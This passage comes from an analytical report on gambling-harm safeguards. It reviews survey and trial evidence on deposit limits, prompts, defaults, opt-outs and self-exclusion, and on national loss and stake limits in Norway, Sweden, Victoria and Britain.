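About a quarter of non-users said that limits, self-exclusion or blocking tools were easy to get round. This criticism has some basis, since online gambling and betting shops have separate self-exclusion schemes. Participants in the Behavioural Insights Team's workshops helped to design a single exclusion covering both online and in-person gambling, which some people who reject the present schemes as useless might accept.

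Parents and gamblers can make a considered choice about a safeguard only if they know roughly what it does and how great the risk is, and can accept the safeguard without fear of punishment. By that standard, the Australian parent with firm rules and an accurate idea of her child's habits has made a considered choice. A bank customer who doesn't disclose her vulnerability because she expects a worse deal has also made a rational decision, but the bank could change her mind by removing that threat.

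### Whether silent people are at greater risk

On average, gamblers who seek help are at greater risk than those who don't. Among people in the YouGov sample with any level of gambling problem, about 54% of those who had used help scored 8 or more, compared with about 12% of those who had not. Opt-in support therefore reaches higher-risk gamblers more often than random selection would.

It still misses many of them. About 32% of those scoring 8 or more had used no help of any kind, which would be roughly 400,000 people if applied to the Gambling Commission's estimate of 1.3 million problem gamblers. The number who have never self-excluded must be far higher.

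Many people also stay silent for years before they declare. GambleAware's *Year-on-year increases highlight crucial role of the National Gambling Support Network* reports that people arriving for treatment had started gambling a median of ten years earlier. Their problems may have begun much later, but *Characteristics of Gamblers Who Use the French National Problem Gambling Helpline* notes that problem gamblers often seek help only after they have run out of other options. Some people who look safe in one year's survey because they haven't asked for help will be in treatment a few years later, with larger debts.

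It is uncertain whether the worst-affected people drop out of surveys. A Swiss study, *Motivating factors and barriers to help-seeking for casino gamblers*, lost 70 of its 339 respondents within six months. Of those who left, 23% were probable pathological gamblers, close to the 20% in the original sample, and fewer had severe mental health problems (11% against 17%). This is mildly reassuring, but everyone in the study had agreed to take part, so the figures don't cover people who refused. Interviewers for the FCA's review went to meet people who were offline, had conditions such as poor eyesight or lived in poorer areas, whereas the two British gambling surveys relied on online panels.

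### Asking about needs instead of vulnerability

The FCA advises companies to avoid the word "vulnerable" with customers, and it seems plausible that more people would answer a question about what they need than one about whether they are vulnerable. The YouGov survey offers an indirect test, because it asked both whether people wanted to cut down and whether they wanted advice, support or treatment. Among those scoring 1 to 7, about 38% wanted to cut down, but only about 19% wanted help. Among those scoring 8 or more, 68% wanted to cut down and 67% wanted help.

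An offer to help people spend less might therefore appeal to about twice as many lower-risk gamblers as an offer of support, but add few of the people at highest risk. People's stated reasons for using limits fit this pattern. In the Behavioural Insights Team's survey, 56% of those who had used limits said they wanted to stay in control or reach a personal goal, and 36% said they had noticed signs of harm.

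New wording would do little to reduce the fear of a worse deal, because a customer who asks for large-print letters still reveals that her eyesight is poor. To answer a question about needs, she also has to know what she can ask for, and the FCA found that many customers don't know this. A bank could instead list what it offers, such as large print, a block on gambling payments or a call about debts, and let people tick what they want. If more people then responded, the increase might be due to the list rather than the word "needs".

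Neither British gambling survey compared two wordings. To isolate the effect of wording, a bank could show every customer the same list of help, randomly introduce it as either support for "vulnerable customers" or a choice of services, and record who responds. It would need to count high-risk customers like Colin separately, because total responses could rise sharply even if no more of these customers responded.

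## Randomised trials of prompts, assisted sign-up and defaults

A randomised trial can show what would happen if a company offered a safeguard in another way, because chance decides who gets which offer. Surveys can't show this, though they can show how people who refuse a safeguard differ from those who accept it. Many of the trials below deal with the problem that someone who wants a limit at noon may not want it at one in the morning, and may not expect at noon to change his mind.

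### Why someone who needs a limit may refuse it

Economists call this pattern present bias. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, studied a simple version of it, in which a person values a course of action today as:

**U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)**

Here u₀ is the person's wellbeing now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are wellbeing in later periods. δ (delta) is ordinary impatience, which grows steadily with delay, and β (beta) is an extra discount on everything in the future. People stick to their plans if β is 1, but change their minds as the moment approaches if it is lower. In February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, most would put it off.

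People can also be wrong about their own β. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they know their β and naive if they expect to have no such bias in future, and they think most people are a mix of the two. Only people who foresee their bias have a reason to restrict their own future choices.

Suppose a late-night betting session gives 60 units of pleasure at the time and causes 100 units of harm later, through lost money and a missed card payment. For simplicity, δ is 1. At noon, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so the session is worth β × (60 − 100), which is negative for everybody. At one in the morning, it is worth 60 − 100β, which is positive for anyone whose β is below 0.6. At noon, setting a limit that would block the session takes 5 units of effort and embarrassment.

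| Person | Actual β | Believed β | Value of the session at 1am | Value he or she predicts at noon | Sets a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | 0.4 | 0.8 | +20, so he bets | −20, so he expects not to bet | No |
| A workmate | 0.5 | 0.5 | +10, so he would bet | +10, so he expects to bet | Yes |
| The nurse | 0.9 | 0.9 | −30, so she doesn't bet | −30, so she expects not to bet | No |

For the workmate, the limit prevents a net loss of 40 units, which he values at 0.5 × 40 = 20, well above the 5 units of effort. Colin believes the limit would prevent nothing, so he declines it. Colin needs the limit more than the workmate does, because he also bets on duller nights. If a session gives only 45 units of pleasure, it is worth 5 to Colin at one in the morning but −5 to the workmate. The company can't tell Colin's refusal from the nurse's.

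If Colin learned his true β, he would value the limit at 0.4 × 40 = 16 and set it. But if setting it required a phone call whose embarrassment he weighed at 18 units, he would refuse even then, because present bias discounts the later benefit but not the immediate embarrassment. The workmate would still accept. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, similarly found with a calibrated model that the drawbacks of committing oneself often outweigh the benefits people perceive, which would explain why so few do it.

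The example suggests two remedies: telling people about their own bias and making sign-up easier. Telling people about their bias did badly in the best test of that remedy.

### Who chose commitment at a gym

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer is worse for anyone who only wants the money, so choosing it looks like an attempt to commit oneself to going. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64% of members chose the conditional offer, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks than they otherwise would have.

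The researchers measured each member's bias separately, by comparing how often members expected to go, how often they went and how much they would pay for an incentive to go more. The average β was 0.55, but members behaved as though they believed it was 0.84. They therefore recognised only about a third of their bias, much as Colin does.

Take-up of the contracts had almost no relationship with members' actual or perceived bias, whereas the simple theory predicts that members more aware of a serious problem would be more likely to sign up. When the researchers told some members how often they had really attended, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their attendance, the members' believed β fell from 0.86 to 0.78, closer to the truth, and fewer of them chose the contracts.

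The fall makes sense because people can fail to keep a gym contract. Colin's limit blocks the session for certain, but the contract only takes $80 from people who fall short, so someone who has just learned how weak-willed she is may expect to lose the money. The researchers estimate that members who took the 12-visit contract were about $19 worse off on average. *When Commitment Fails* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Average savings rose a good deal, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

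Confusion probably also affected the gym members' choices. Carrera and colleagues report that between 27% and 34% of members accepted a contract to go *less* often, and that about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, which is hard to explain as self-control.

This evidence is a reason not to treat sign-up as a measure of need. A register full of people who agreed to something unfamiliar may include few people like Colin. The evidence does not show that deposit limits harm the people who set them, since a limit carries no fine.

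### Prompting gamblers to set a limit

The clearest trial in gambling distinguishes between setting a limit and gambling less. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) followed 4,328 new customers of Paf, a publicly governed gambling company from the Åland Islands, for 90 days. All lived in mainland Finland and mainly played online slots. Paf's software randomly assigned them to see a prompt at one of three moments or not at all. The prompt, which they could decline, asked how much they were prepared to spend each week. Customers who saw no prompt could still find the deposit limit tool on their profile page.

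| When the prompt appeared | Customers | Set a limit | Of those, later raised or removed it | Median net loss (whole sample = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,065 | 6.5% | 40.6% | 99.8 |
| During registration | 1,098 | 45.0% | 31.4% | 100.0 |
| Before the first deposit | 1,110 | 38.8% | 29.2% | 100.0 |
| After the first deposit | 1,055 | 21.9% | 39.0% | 99.8 |

A single question on the registration form raised limit-setting nearly sevenfold. Asking it only after the customer had deposited money halved the effect, which fits the idea that people make these decisions better before they start gambling. But losses were practically identical across the groups (last column), even among the most active tenth of customers, who lost roughly 20 times as much as the rest of the sample.

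Several things could have weakened the limits' effect. More than a quarter of the customers never came back after their first day, so a weekly cap had no later gambling to restrict. Customers chose the amount themselves, and about a third of those who set a limit later raised or removed it, a change that took seven days to come into force. Anyone who reached the limit could also open an account elsewhere. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the customers who most needed a limit didn't set one, set it too high or removed it. Paf paid for Ivanova's doctoral post, though it is unlikely to have wanted a finding that its tool made no difference.

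The trial also shows that comparing people who set limits with people who don't is misleading. Among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit lost considerably more than those who didn't, probably because they already knew they had a problem. Among those who saw the prompt at registration, people who set a limit and kept it lost less than people who declined. The tool was the same in both groups, but the prompt had brought in more cautious customers.

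Heirene and Wohl (2025) argue that there is robust evidence that limits prevent harm, and that critics who call take-up "alarmingly low" never say what it should be. They are right about the critics, since nobody wants every lottery player to have a limit. Their evidence that limits prevent harm includes a trial by Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*. Customers in the trial who set limits cut their betting and losses significantly compared with those who didn't. But the trial randomised only who received a message about limits, and customers chose whether to set one. Some of those who did might have cut down anyway, as might some people who join Gamstop.

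The messages led few people to set a limit. Among about 25,000 users of Australian betting sites, 0.71% of those who got a message set one, compared with 0.08% of those who didn't, according to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review. That is about nine times the rate. Paf put its question in a form that customers were already filling in, whereas the Australian messages interrupted people who were doing something else.

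Two newer studies were no more successful. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a trial with 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had spent at least £150 on gambling within 30 days. One group received a message in the bank's app about its free spending limits and gambling blocks, a second received a message inviting them to guess how much they spent, and a third received no message. Nearly two-thirds of those sent a message opened it. Over the next 11 weeks, 1.1% of the first group, 0.8% of the second and 1.0% of the third set up a limit or block. Take-up was therefore lower in the second group than in the third, although the team's summary describes slight increases from both messages. Gambling deposits fell by 1.2% in the first group and 3.0% in the second, which could easily be chance.

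The team mostly blames the next step, which required customers to contact the bank's staff to set a tool. For Colin, this is the 18-unit phone call. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (2026) tested a video and a quiz that corrected common mistakes about gambling. Neither changed how much people gambled, or how often they took breaks, excluded themselves or changed their loss limits. But by one measure, players who had to see the material before a game lost less than players who could choose whether to see it.

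### Changing the menu

Even if few people set a limit, a company might help those who do to choose a sensible one. In 2020, the Behavioural Insights Team invited 45,000 existing customers of the betting company bet365 to set a deposit limit. Some saw the usual drop-down menu, with amounts up to £100,000. Others saw a menu that stopped at £250, or an empty box for typing an amount. The researchers suspected that the huge figures acted as anchors, making a large limit look normal.

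Only 1,731 customers (4%) set a limit, but the menu clearly affected the limits they chose. The team estimates that limits were 45% lower with the short menu and 46% lower with the empty box than with the usual menu. The headline averages, which fell from £1,601 to about £867 a day, are unrepresentative of almost all customers because a few chose enormous limits. The median daily limit was £14 with the usual menu, £8 with the short one and £7 with the box.

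It is unclear whether they then gambled less. Among customers who had set a limit, deposits over the next 30 days were 4% lower with the short menu and 18% lower with the box, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among all the customers the company invited, average deposits were £399 with the usual menu, £423 with the short one and £402 with the box. The change reached 4% of people, so it could hardly have moved those averages.

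In a second trial at bet365, the Behavioural Insights Team (2021) added commitment devices as extra steps in setting a limit. Fewer people set limits, though the limits may have been lower. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that the extra reading put people off, or that being asked why they wanted a limit made them feel bad. Both explanations fit the model, since extra reading and feeling bad would each add to the immediate burden of setting a limit.

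A default removes that burden. In an online experiment with 2,114 British adults, the Behavioural Insights Team asked people to imagine setting a limit. Those who had to type in an amount chose £80 on average. The average was £62 when £50 was already filled in and could be overwritten, and £57 when changing it took an extra step. Most participants in the default groups said a limit would make them feel more secure. However, participants had no money at stake and were not trying to win back a recent loss.

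Offering a gentler option can also draw people away from a stronger one. In another online experiment, with 6,049 gamblers, the Behavioural Insights Team offered some people only a bank block on gambling payments and others a choice between the block and a spending limit. Adding the limit increased the use of tools among people at little or no risk. But it may also have led some people at higher risk to choose the limit instead of the block, a shift that the total number of sign-ups would not show.

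### Opting out of betting offers

*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian trial of people who bet regularly on sport and racing and were willing to stop receiving emails, texts and app notifications from betting companies. The researchers randomly assigned some to opt out and the rest to carry on as usual, then surveyed everyone every two days for a fortnight. The opt-out group placed 23% fewer bets than the control group, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer harms, such as distress about their betting.

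The effect of opting out is probably smaller than reported. The researchers asked for proof that participants had opted out with every company, and dropped 151 people who didn't supply it. This left only 96 people in the opt-out group, compared with 131 in the control group, who didn't have to prove anything. People organised enough to cancel every subscription and send screenshots may already have been cutting down on gambling. The two groups were similar in age, sex and level of gambling problem, which is somewhat reassuring, but those measures don't capture motivation. Participants also reported their own outcomes, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

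The missing 151, about six in ten of those asked to opt out, never showed that they had done it, although everyone in the study had said they were willing to and the researchers offered up to A$50 extra for completing the surveys. If offers do cause this much betting, a company could switch them off for everyone until a customer asks for them, and Colin wouldn't need to find the unsubscribe link for each of his accounts.

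### Phone limits that people choose themselves

Time limits on phones have done better than deposit limits. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a trial in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. All installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The app also let a randomly chosen group set a daily limit for each social media app, their browser and YouTube. A new limit took effect the next day, and users could not usually override it at once.

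Of those who had the feature, 89% used it, although nobody required or paid them to. Their use of these apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group, and the reduction lasted through 12 weeks. On average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

Take-up of 89% is far higher than on Instagram, where under 2% of teenagers switched on Take a Break. One reason is that the participants were adults who had agreed to install a screen-time app for a study, though only about a quarter of them had expressed interest in limits at the start. The larger reason is probably that the surveys led people step by step through setting limits that matched the use they had said they wanted. In their 2026 summary of the work, Allcott and colleagues accept that simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect.

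For three weeks, a separate part of the trial paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. The researchers combined the two results in a model and estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of daily use. Self-chosen limits therefore removed a little under half of the use that people would have preferred to avoid. The estimate varies widely between participants, with less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

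Participants with limits reported less compulsive use, such as losing sleep because of their phones. Their general wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants who were paid to cut back reduced their use more, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they concentrated better. Their happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. These gains are modest, though the trial measured at most six weeks of lower use and took place before short videos came to dominate these apps.

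### Help with writing an advance directive

The strongest evidence for assisted sign-up comes from psychiatry. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well writes down how they want doctors to treat them in a later crisis, when they may be unable to decide. Colin does something similar when he agrees at noon to a lock on his account at night. In an American trial that Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published in 2006, 469 patients with severe mental illness either had a session with a trained helper or received written information. Of those with a helper, 61% completed a directive or named someone to decide for them, compared with 3% of the others.

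People who complete a directive do not necessarily benefit from it. In *Psychiatric Advance Directives, a Possible Way to Overcome Coercion and Promote Empowerment*, Khazaal, Manghi and colleagues (2014) found that early studies had mixed results on coercion and hospital use. A later French trial had more encouraging results. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) studied 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been hospitalised against their will in the previous year. Half could meet a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness and training in supporting others, who helped them write a directive and share it with their psychiatrist. The control group received full information about directives and was free to write one.

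| Outcome after 12 months | With a peer worker | Information only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Used it in a crisis | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| At least one compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| At least one admission of any kind | 35.7% | 39.9% |

About one fewer patient had a compulsory admission for every eight offered the help. In the control group, every patient who went into hospital was admitted compulsorily at least once, while in the other group 17 of the 70 who went in were admitted only voluntarily (last row). The help seems to have changed how patients entered hospital more than whether they needed to.

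The directive may not explain the whole difference in compulsory admissions. The peer-worker group had 26 fewer patients with a compulsory admission, but only 29 of its patients used their directive in a crisis, and staff followed it for 22. For the directive alone to explain the difference, nearly every use would have had to prevent a compulsory admission. Talking to someone who had been through the same thing may have helped independently, and patients in this group also reported fewer symptoms and a stronger sense of recovery. Patients and psychiatrists knew who was in which group, which could have influenced decisions about admission. Still, compulsory admission is a hard outcome that matters a great deal to patients, and an earlier pooled analysis of five trials, which Tinland and colleagues cite, found a 25% reduction.

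In the control group, 93% did not write a directive, although they knew what one was and had a recent, frightening reason to want one. A bank or betting company might therefore get far more sign-ups by having staff fill in the form with customers than by rewriting its messages. This would cost more per customer, and someone would have to decide which customers to call.

### Defaults in general

Defaults require no form, and experiments in many fields have tested how strongly they affect people's choices. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share choosing an option from 50% to 75%. Effects varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults worked better when people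 saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

Such averages are too high if journals prefer striking results. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a larger meta-analysis of all kinds of nudges, which had reported an average effect of 0.43. After they corrected for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.04, which would raise a rate of 50% to less than 52%. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos also found that nudges in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points across 126 trials by two American government nudge units, including unpublished trials.

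Neither correction fairly estimates the effect of defaults alone. The reanalysis pooled them with reminders and information, which tend to have weaker effects, and the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails and seldom changed a default. Defaults do seem to have some effect, since most TikTok users kept a daily reminder that was already on. But the corrections are a good reason to distrust the 0.68. A pooled average across organ donation, pensions and printer settings is also weak evidence of how a default would work for Colin at one in the morning, when he wants the limit gone.

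### Information for every patient

Some clinics give all patients the same information to protect those who can't safely say they are vulnerable. Partner violence is the main example. A doctor can ask each woman whether her partner hurts her, but a woman who fears him, or fears losing her children, may say no. The doctor can instead give every patient a card listing where to get help and suggest passing it on to a friend, so that a woman who needs it can take it without revealing why.

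Joanne Klevens and colleagues compared the two approaches in a trial published in 2012, with 2,708 women at clinics in the Chicago area. One group answered screening questions on a computer and received a list of local services, a second received only the list, and a third received neither. A year later, the three groups did not differ in quality of life or in how many women had experienced further violence. This is a point in favour of offering the list without asking questions, although women who received only the list did no better than those who received nothing.

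A fuller version of universal education did slightly better. Elizabeth Miller and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with 3,687 women aged 16 to 29 in 25 family planning clinics in Pennsylvania. In some clinics, staff gave every patient a small card and talked briefly about healthy and unhealthy relationships, whether or not she disclosed anything. Women in those clinics later knew more about sources of help and felt more able to use them. Across the whole group, neither violence nor reproductive coercion, which includes a partner's interference with contraception, fell significantly. Coercion did fall among women who had reported the most of it at the start, but a result in one subgroup is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

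These trials suggest that clinics can inform women without requiring them to disclose violence to get help. It may be unreasonable to expect a card to stop a violent man, because preventing the violence takes more than information.

### Sign-up, behaviour and harm

Sign-up is the easiest outcome to change and the one that matters least by itself.

| Trial | Sign-up | Behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
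| Prompt to set a deposit limit (Ivanova and colleagues) | 6.5% without a prompt, 22% to 45% with one | No detectable change in losses | Not measured |
| Messages in a banking app (Behavioural Insights Team) | 1.0% without a message, 0.8% and 1.1% with one | No significant change in deposits | Not measured |
| Guided phone limits (Allcott and colleagues) | 89% used them | 16% less use | Less compulsive use, no clear change in wellbeing |
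| Opting out of betting offers (Rockloff and colleagues) | About 4 in 10 of those asked proved it | 39% less spending | 67% fewer harms, probably an overestimate |
| Help with advance directives (Tinland and colleagues) | 7.1% without help, 54.6% with it | Not applicable | Compulsory admissions down from 39.9% to 27.0% |

Part of the drop between the columns arises because the average includes customers whose behaviour the prompt didn't change. In the Paf trial, about 35% of prompted customers set a limit, 29 percentage points more than in the control group. Even if a limit cut each extra person's losses by a fifth, the average loss would fall by only about 6%. The trial could not have detected a fall that small, because its margin of error ran from losses about 20% lower to 7% higher. The result is good evidence that a prompt does little for customers as a whole, but it doesn't show that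 limits are useless to the people who keep them.

In the two trials with the most convincing benefits, on phone use and compulsory admission, people had guidance in setting up a safeguard that suited their own wishes, and the safeguard was still in place when those wishes might have changed. Paf's prompt, by contrast, gave customers a box to type a limit in and let them remove the limit after a week's wait.

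None of the gambling trials gave randomly chosen customers a real default limit and then measured their debts. A company could run such a trial cheaply by starting half its new accounts with a limit of £100 a month and half with none, letting everyone change the setting after a day's delay, and asking both groups about missed bills a year later. It would also need customers' consent to look at their spending elsewhere, since those who moved to another site would otherwise count as successes.

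## Before-and-after studies of limits that apply to everyone

Governments have gone further than the trials by imposing limits on whole markets. Researchers can compare gambling before and after such a rule, but other changes at the same time could also explain the difference. The heaviest gamblers may move to sites that ignore the rule, and surveys of licensed companies' customers will tend to miss them.

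### Norway's monthly loss limit

Since 2016, the state company Norsk Tipping, which runs most legal gambling in Norway, has capped each customer's losses at NOK 20,000 (about €1,700) a month. The cap covers net losses across all the company's games, and customers must register to play anything except paper scratch cards (*Concentration of gambling spending by product type*). Customers under 25 now have lower caps. For those aged 22 to 24, the maximum is NOK 5,000 a month (Focus Gaming News, *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?*).

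Problem gambling in Norway fell significantly between surveys in 2019 and 2022, according to the government's action plan, *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029*. The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy* puts the fall at about half. But the cap had already been in place for three years in 2019, so the surveys don't compare Norway with and without it. In the years before the 2022 survey, Norway also tightened some loss limits, restricted gambling advertising and did more to block payments to foreign sites, and the surveys can't separate the effects of these measures. Norsk Tipping's later figures show some increase in problem gambling, especially among young men.

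The cap places very little burden on recreational gamblers. *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report by the Norwegian gambling regulator Lotteritilsynet, counts about 5,100 customers a month who lose more than NOK 10,000 at Norsk Tipping. About 1.8 million people play the company's games online in a typical three months, so even a cap of NOK 10,000, half the current one, would affect only about one in 350 of them. All these customers do give up anonymity, because the company can enforce a monthly limit only if it knows who is playing. Norsk Tipping also uses the records to score its customers for risk, so in Norway the universal limit has not replaced profiling.

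The details of a limit can undo much of its effect. Norsk Rikstoto, which has the monopoly on horse-race betting, lets customers add their winnings from the past 365 days to their loss limit. Of its high-risk customers, 97% have switched this option on. They can keep betting heavily for a long time, though they may not be putting new money into their accounts. A technical fault also let 806 customers bet beyond their limits at some point between December 2022 and September 2025.

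### Whether Norwegians moved to foreign sites

Lotteritilsynet regularly surveys people who gamble online and asks where they last played.

| Share who last played on a foreign site | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino games | 43% | 44% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Live sports betting | 29% | 32% | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Other sports betting | 17% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The steepest fall came in 2023, when the survey switched from telephone interviews to an online panel, so the new method may account for much of it. The switch doesn't affect the later fall in casino play, from 18% to 10%. Lotteritilsynet attributes the decline mostly to a ban on processing payments for unlicensed gambling. Since 2025 it has also been able to make internet providers block sites, and it has blocked 238. These figures show that a country can keep strict loss limits without a growing share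 of players using foreign sites, at least if it also obstructs those sites.

The amounts of money are less reassuring. Norsk Tipping estimates it had 65% of the Norwegian online casino market in 2025, measured by money. If the other 35% came from the 10% of players who had last used a foreign site, they lost about five times as much per person as players who had last used a Norwegian one. Heavy gamblers may have left to escape the limit, or people may gamble more heavily on foreign sites because nothing stops them.

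Calls to the national gambling helpline show a similar pattern. In 2025 the helpline received 422 first-time calls mainly about online casino games, up from 281 the year before. Of the 422 callers, 65% mentioned only foreign companies, 4% mentioned only Norsk Tipping and 26% mentioned both. Norsk Tipping's customers therefore seem to get into serious trouble much less often than its market share would suggest. The 110 callers who had used both may include people who reached their Norsk Tipping limit and then moved to a foreign company, but the figures don't show which they used first. In SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026), the regulator warns that players stopped by the limits may end up with illegal operators.

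An earlier survey found little sign of this. Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths asked 2,352 of Norsk Tipping's online customers about the cap soon after it began. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that four-fifths liked the cap and very few had played elsewhere after reaching their limit. However, anyone who had left Norsk Tipping altogether was unlikely to be in the sample.

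Norway's bingo halls provide a more recent test. In 2025, players had to start registering to use electronic bingo games, and loss limits followed during the year. The halls' turnover fell by 20%, or about NOK 930 million, and an official at the regulator thought the new rules were probably the cause (PressGiochi's *Norvegia, il bingo rallenta nel 2025* (2026)). But turnover counts winnings that players bet again, so it can fall by a much larger percentage than losses. In Lotteritilsynet's preliminary figures for the whole private market, which seems to consist mostly of these halls, turnover fell by 13% and players' losses by 6%.

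### Sweden's cap at each company

Sweden licenses many competing companies, and its temporary cap applied to each one separately. From 2 July 2020 to 14 November 2021, nobody could deposit more than SEK 5,000 (about €470) a week with any one online casino. The government introduced the cap because it feared that the pandemic would increase problem gambling.

Håkansson (2022), in *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems*, surveyed 619 customers of the state-owned company Svenska Spel who had reached the limit that summer. The 372 who knew that the new rule had limited them answered the remaining questions. About 39% said their total gambling had fallen, 47% said it had stayed about the same and 8% said it had risen.

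The cap worked less well for the people who most needed it. Among those at moderate risk or worse, 42% said they had played more online casino games with other companies, compared with 19% of the rest. They were also more likely to say their gambling had increased overall (11% against 2%), yet more of them approved of the rule (56% against 42%). Many may have wanted a limit that applied across sites. More than four in five respondents had used at least two companies since the cap began, and a customer with accounts at five companies could deposit SEK 25,000 a week within the rules.

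Håkansson did not ask whether the other companies had licences, so the survey can't show how many people moved to the black market. It also relies on people's own judgement of how their gambling changed and has no comparison group. About 14% of Swedish online gambling took place outside the licensed market in 2023, according to Dagens PS's *Norge vill blockera Polymarket* (2026), but the cap had ended more than a year earlier.

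The Swedish regulator's interim report found strengths and weaknesses in the rules. For a future crisis, it preferred limits on every type of betting (SBC News' *Swedish Inspectorate backs loss limits as future bulwark against problem gambling* (2022)). Focus Gaming News' *Sweden drops proposal for new online casino deposit limit* reports that the government planned a new cap of SEK 4,000 for February 2022 but dropped it. Spain has since tried a single deposit limit across all companies, according to Triad City Beat's *Online Casino Regulation Changes Around the World in 2026* (2026). Customers can raise it after a delay.

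### Voluntary and compulsory limits in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria has used YourPlay, a card-based system for gaming machines, in voluntary and compulsory form. It lets players track their spending and set limits on their time and losses, and has been available on every machine in the state since December 2015. In the original scheme, use was optional, and players could choose any limit and keep playing after reaching it.

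Hardly anyone in pubs and clubs used YourPlay. Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of YourPlay*, found that sessions with a YourPlay card accounted for 0.01% of the turnover of these venues' machines in 2017/18. Gamblers' reluctance was part of the reason, but cards were also hard to get. Researchers posing as customers got a working card with the limit they wanted on only 24 of 157 visits, and on ten visits staff actively discouraged them from joining.

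Use of YourPlay was much higher at Melbourne's Crown casino, even while the scheme was voluntary, because a card with a limit on it unlocked machines that allowed faster play and larger bets. This gave customers a reason to set a limit so high that it would never stop them. In January 2019, among all YourPlay users who had set a daily loss limit, most of whom were Crown customers, the median limit was A$50,000 and the most common was A$1 million.

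On 14 December 2023, YourPlay became compulsory for everyone using a gaming machine at Crown. According to the Premier of Victoria's *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm* (2023), customers must set limits on both time and losses. Anyone who reaches a limit can't use the casino's machines for 24 hours or seven days, depending on the type of limit they chose. Crown Melbourne reports more than 317,000 sign-ups in 2024 and another 264,672 in 2025. In 2018, only 8,203 people used YourPlay there for the first time. Sign-ups and first-time users are different measures, but the increase is clearly large.

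It is much less clear whether the compulsory scheme reduced losses. Crown's report doesn't give the limits customers chose or how much they lost. If many still choose A$1 million, the scheme protects few people even though nearly everyone has a limit. At least some customers set limits low enough to reach, since the state regulator, the VGCCC, found that 22 had been able to keep playing after reaching theirs in the first seven months.

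A customer whom Crown locks out can also gamble at a pub. A bill from November 2024 would make YourPlay compulsory there too (Tonkin, 2025, *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024*). If pubs and clubs adopted it at different times, researchers could compare losses at venues that had switched with losses at those that had not, and see whether gamblers moved between them.

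### Britain's stake limits

Britain limits the size of each bet on online slots instead of the total loss. The limit has been £5 a spin for players aged 25 or over since April 2025, and £2 for players aged 18 to 24 since May 2025. Companies already have to know their customers' ages, so the lower limit required no new information.

This rule doesn't affect someone who usually stakes 20p a spin. It slows the heaviest betting, but losses can still be large because it doesn't limit how long someone plays. If Colin played 600 spins an hour on a slot that keeps 5% of stakes on average, he would lose about £150 an hour at the £5 limit and about £60 an hour at the £2 limit.

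It is hard to tell from national statistics whether the limits reduced harm. Fieldwork for the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)* ran from January 2025 to January 2026, so its results mix answers from before and after the limits took effect in April 2025. Profits from online slots had already grown by 15% in the year to March 2025, according to *New GSGB data* by the campaign group Gambling with Lives, so the limits could have slowed the growth even if profits kept rising after April.

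Comparing customers just below and just above the age of 25 would be more informative. They probably gamble in similar ways, but the younger group has a limit of £2 and the older group has a limit of £5. If the younger group lost less in total than the older group after May 2025, but not before, the lower limit would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need bank records as well as company data to check that the younger group hadn't moved to unlicensed sites.

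### Why one limit fails people on low incomes

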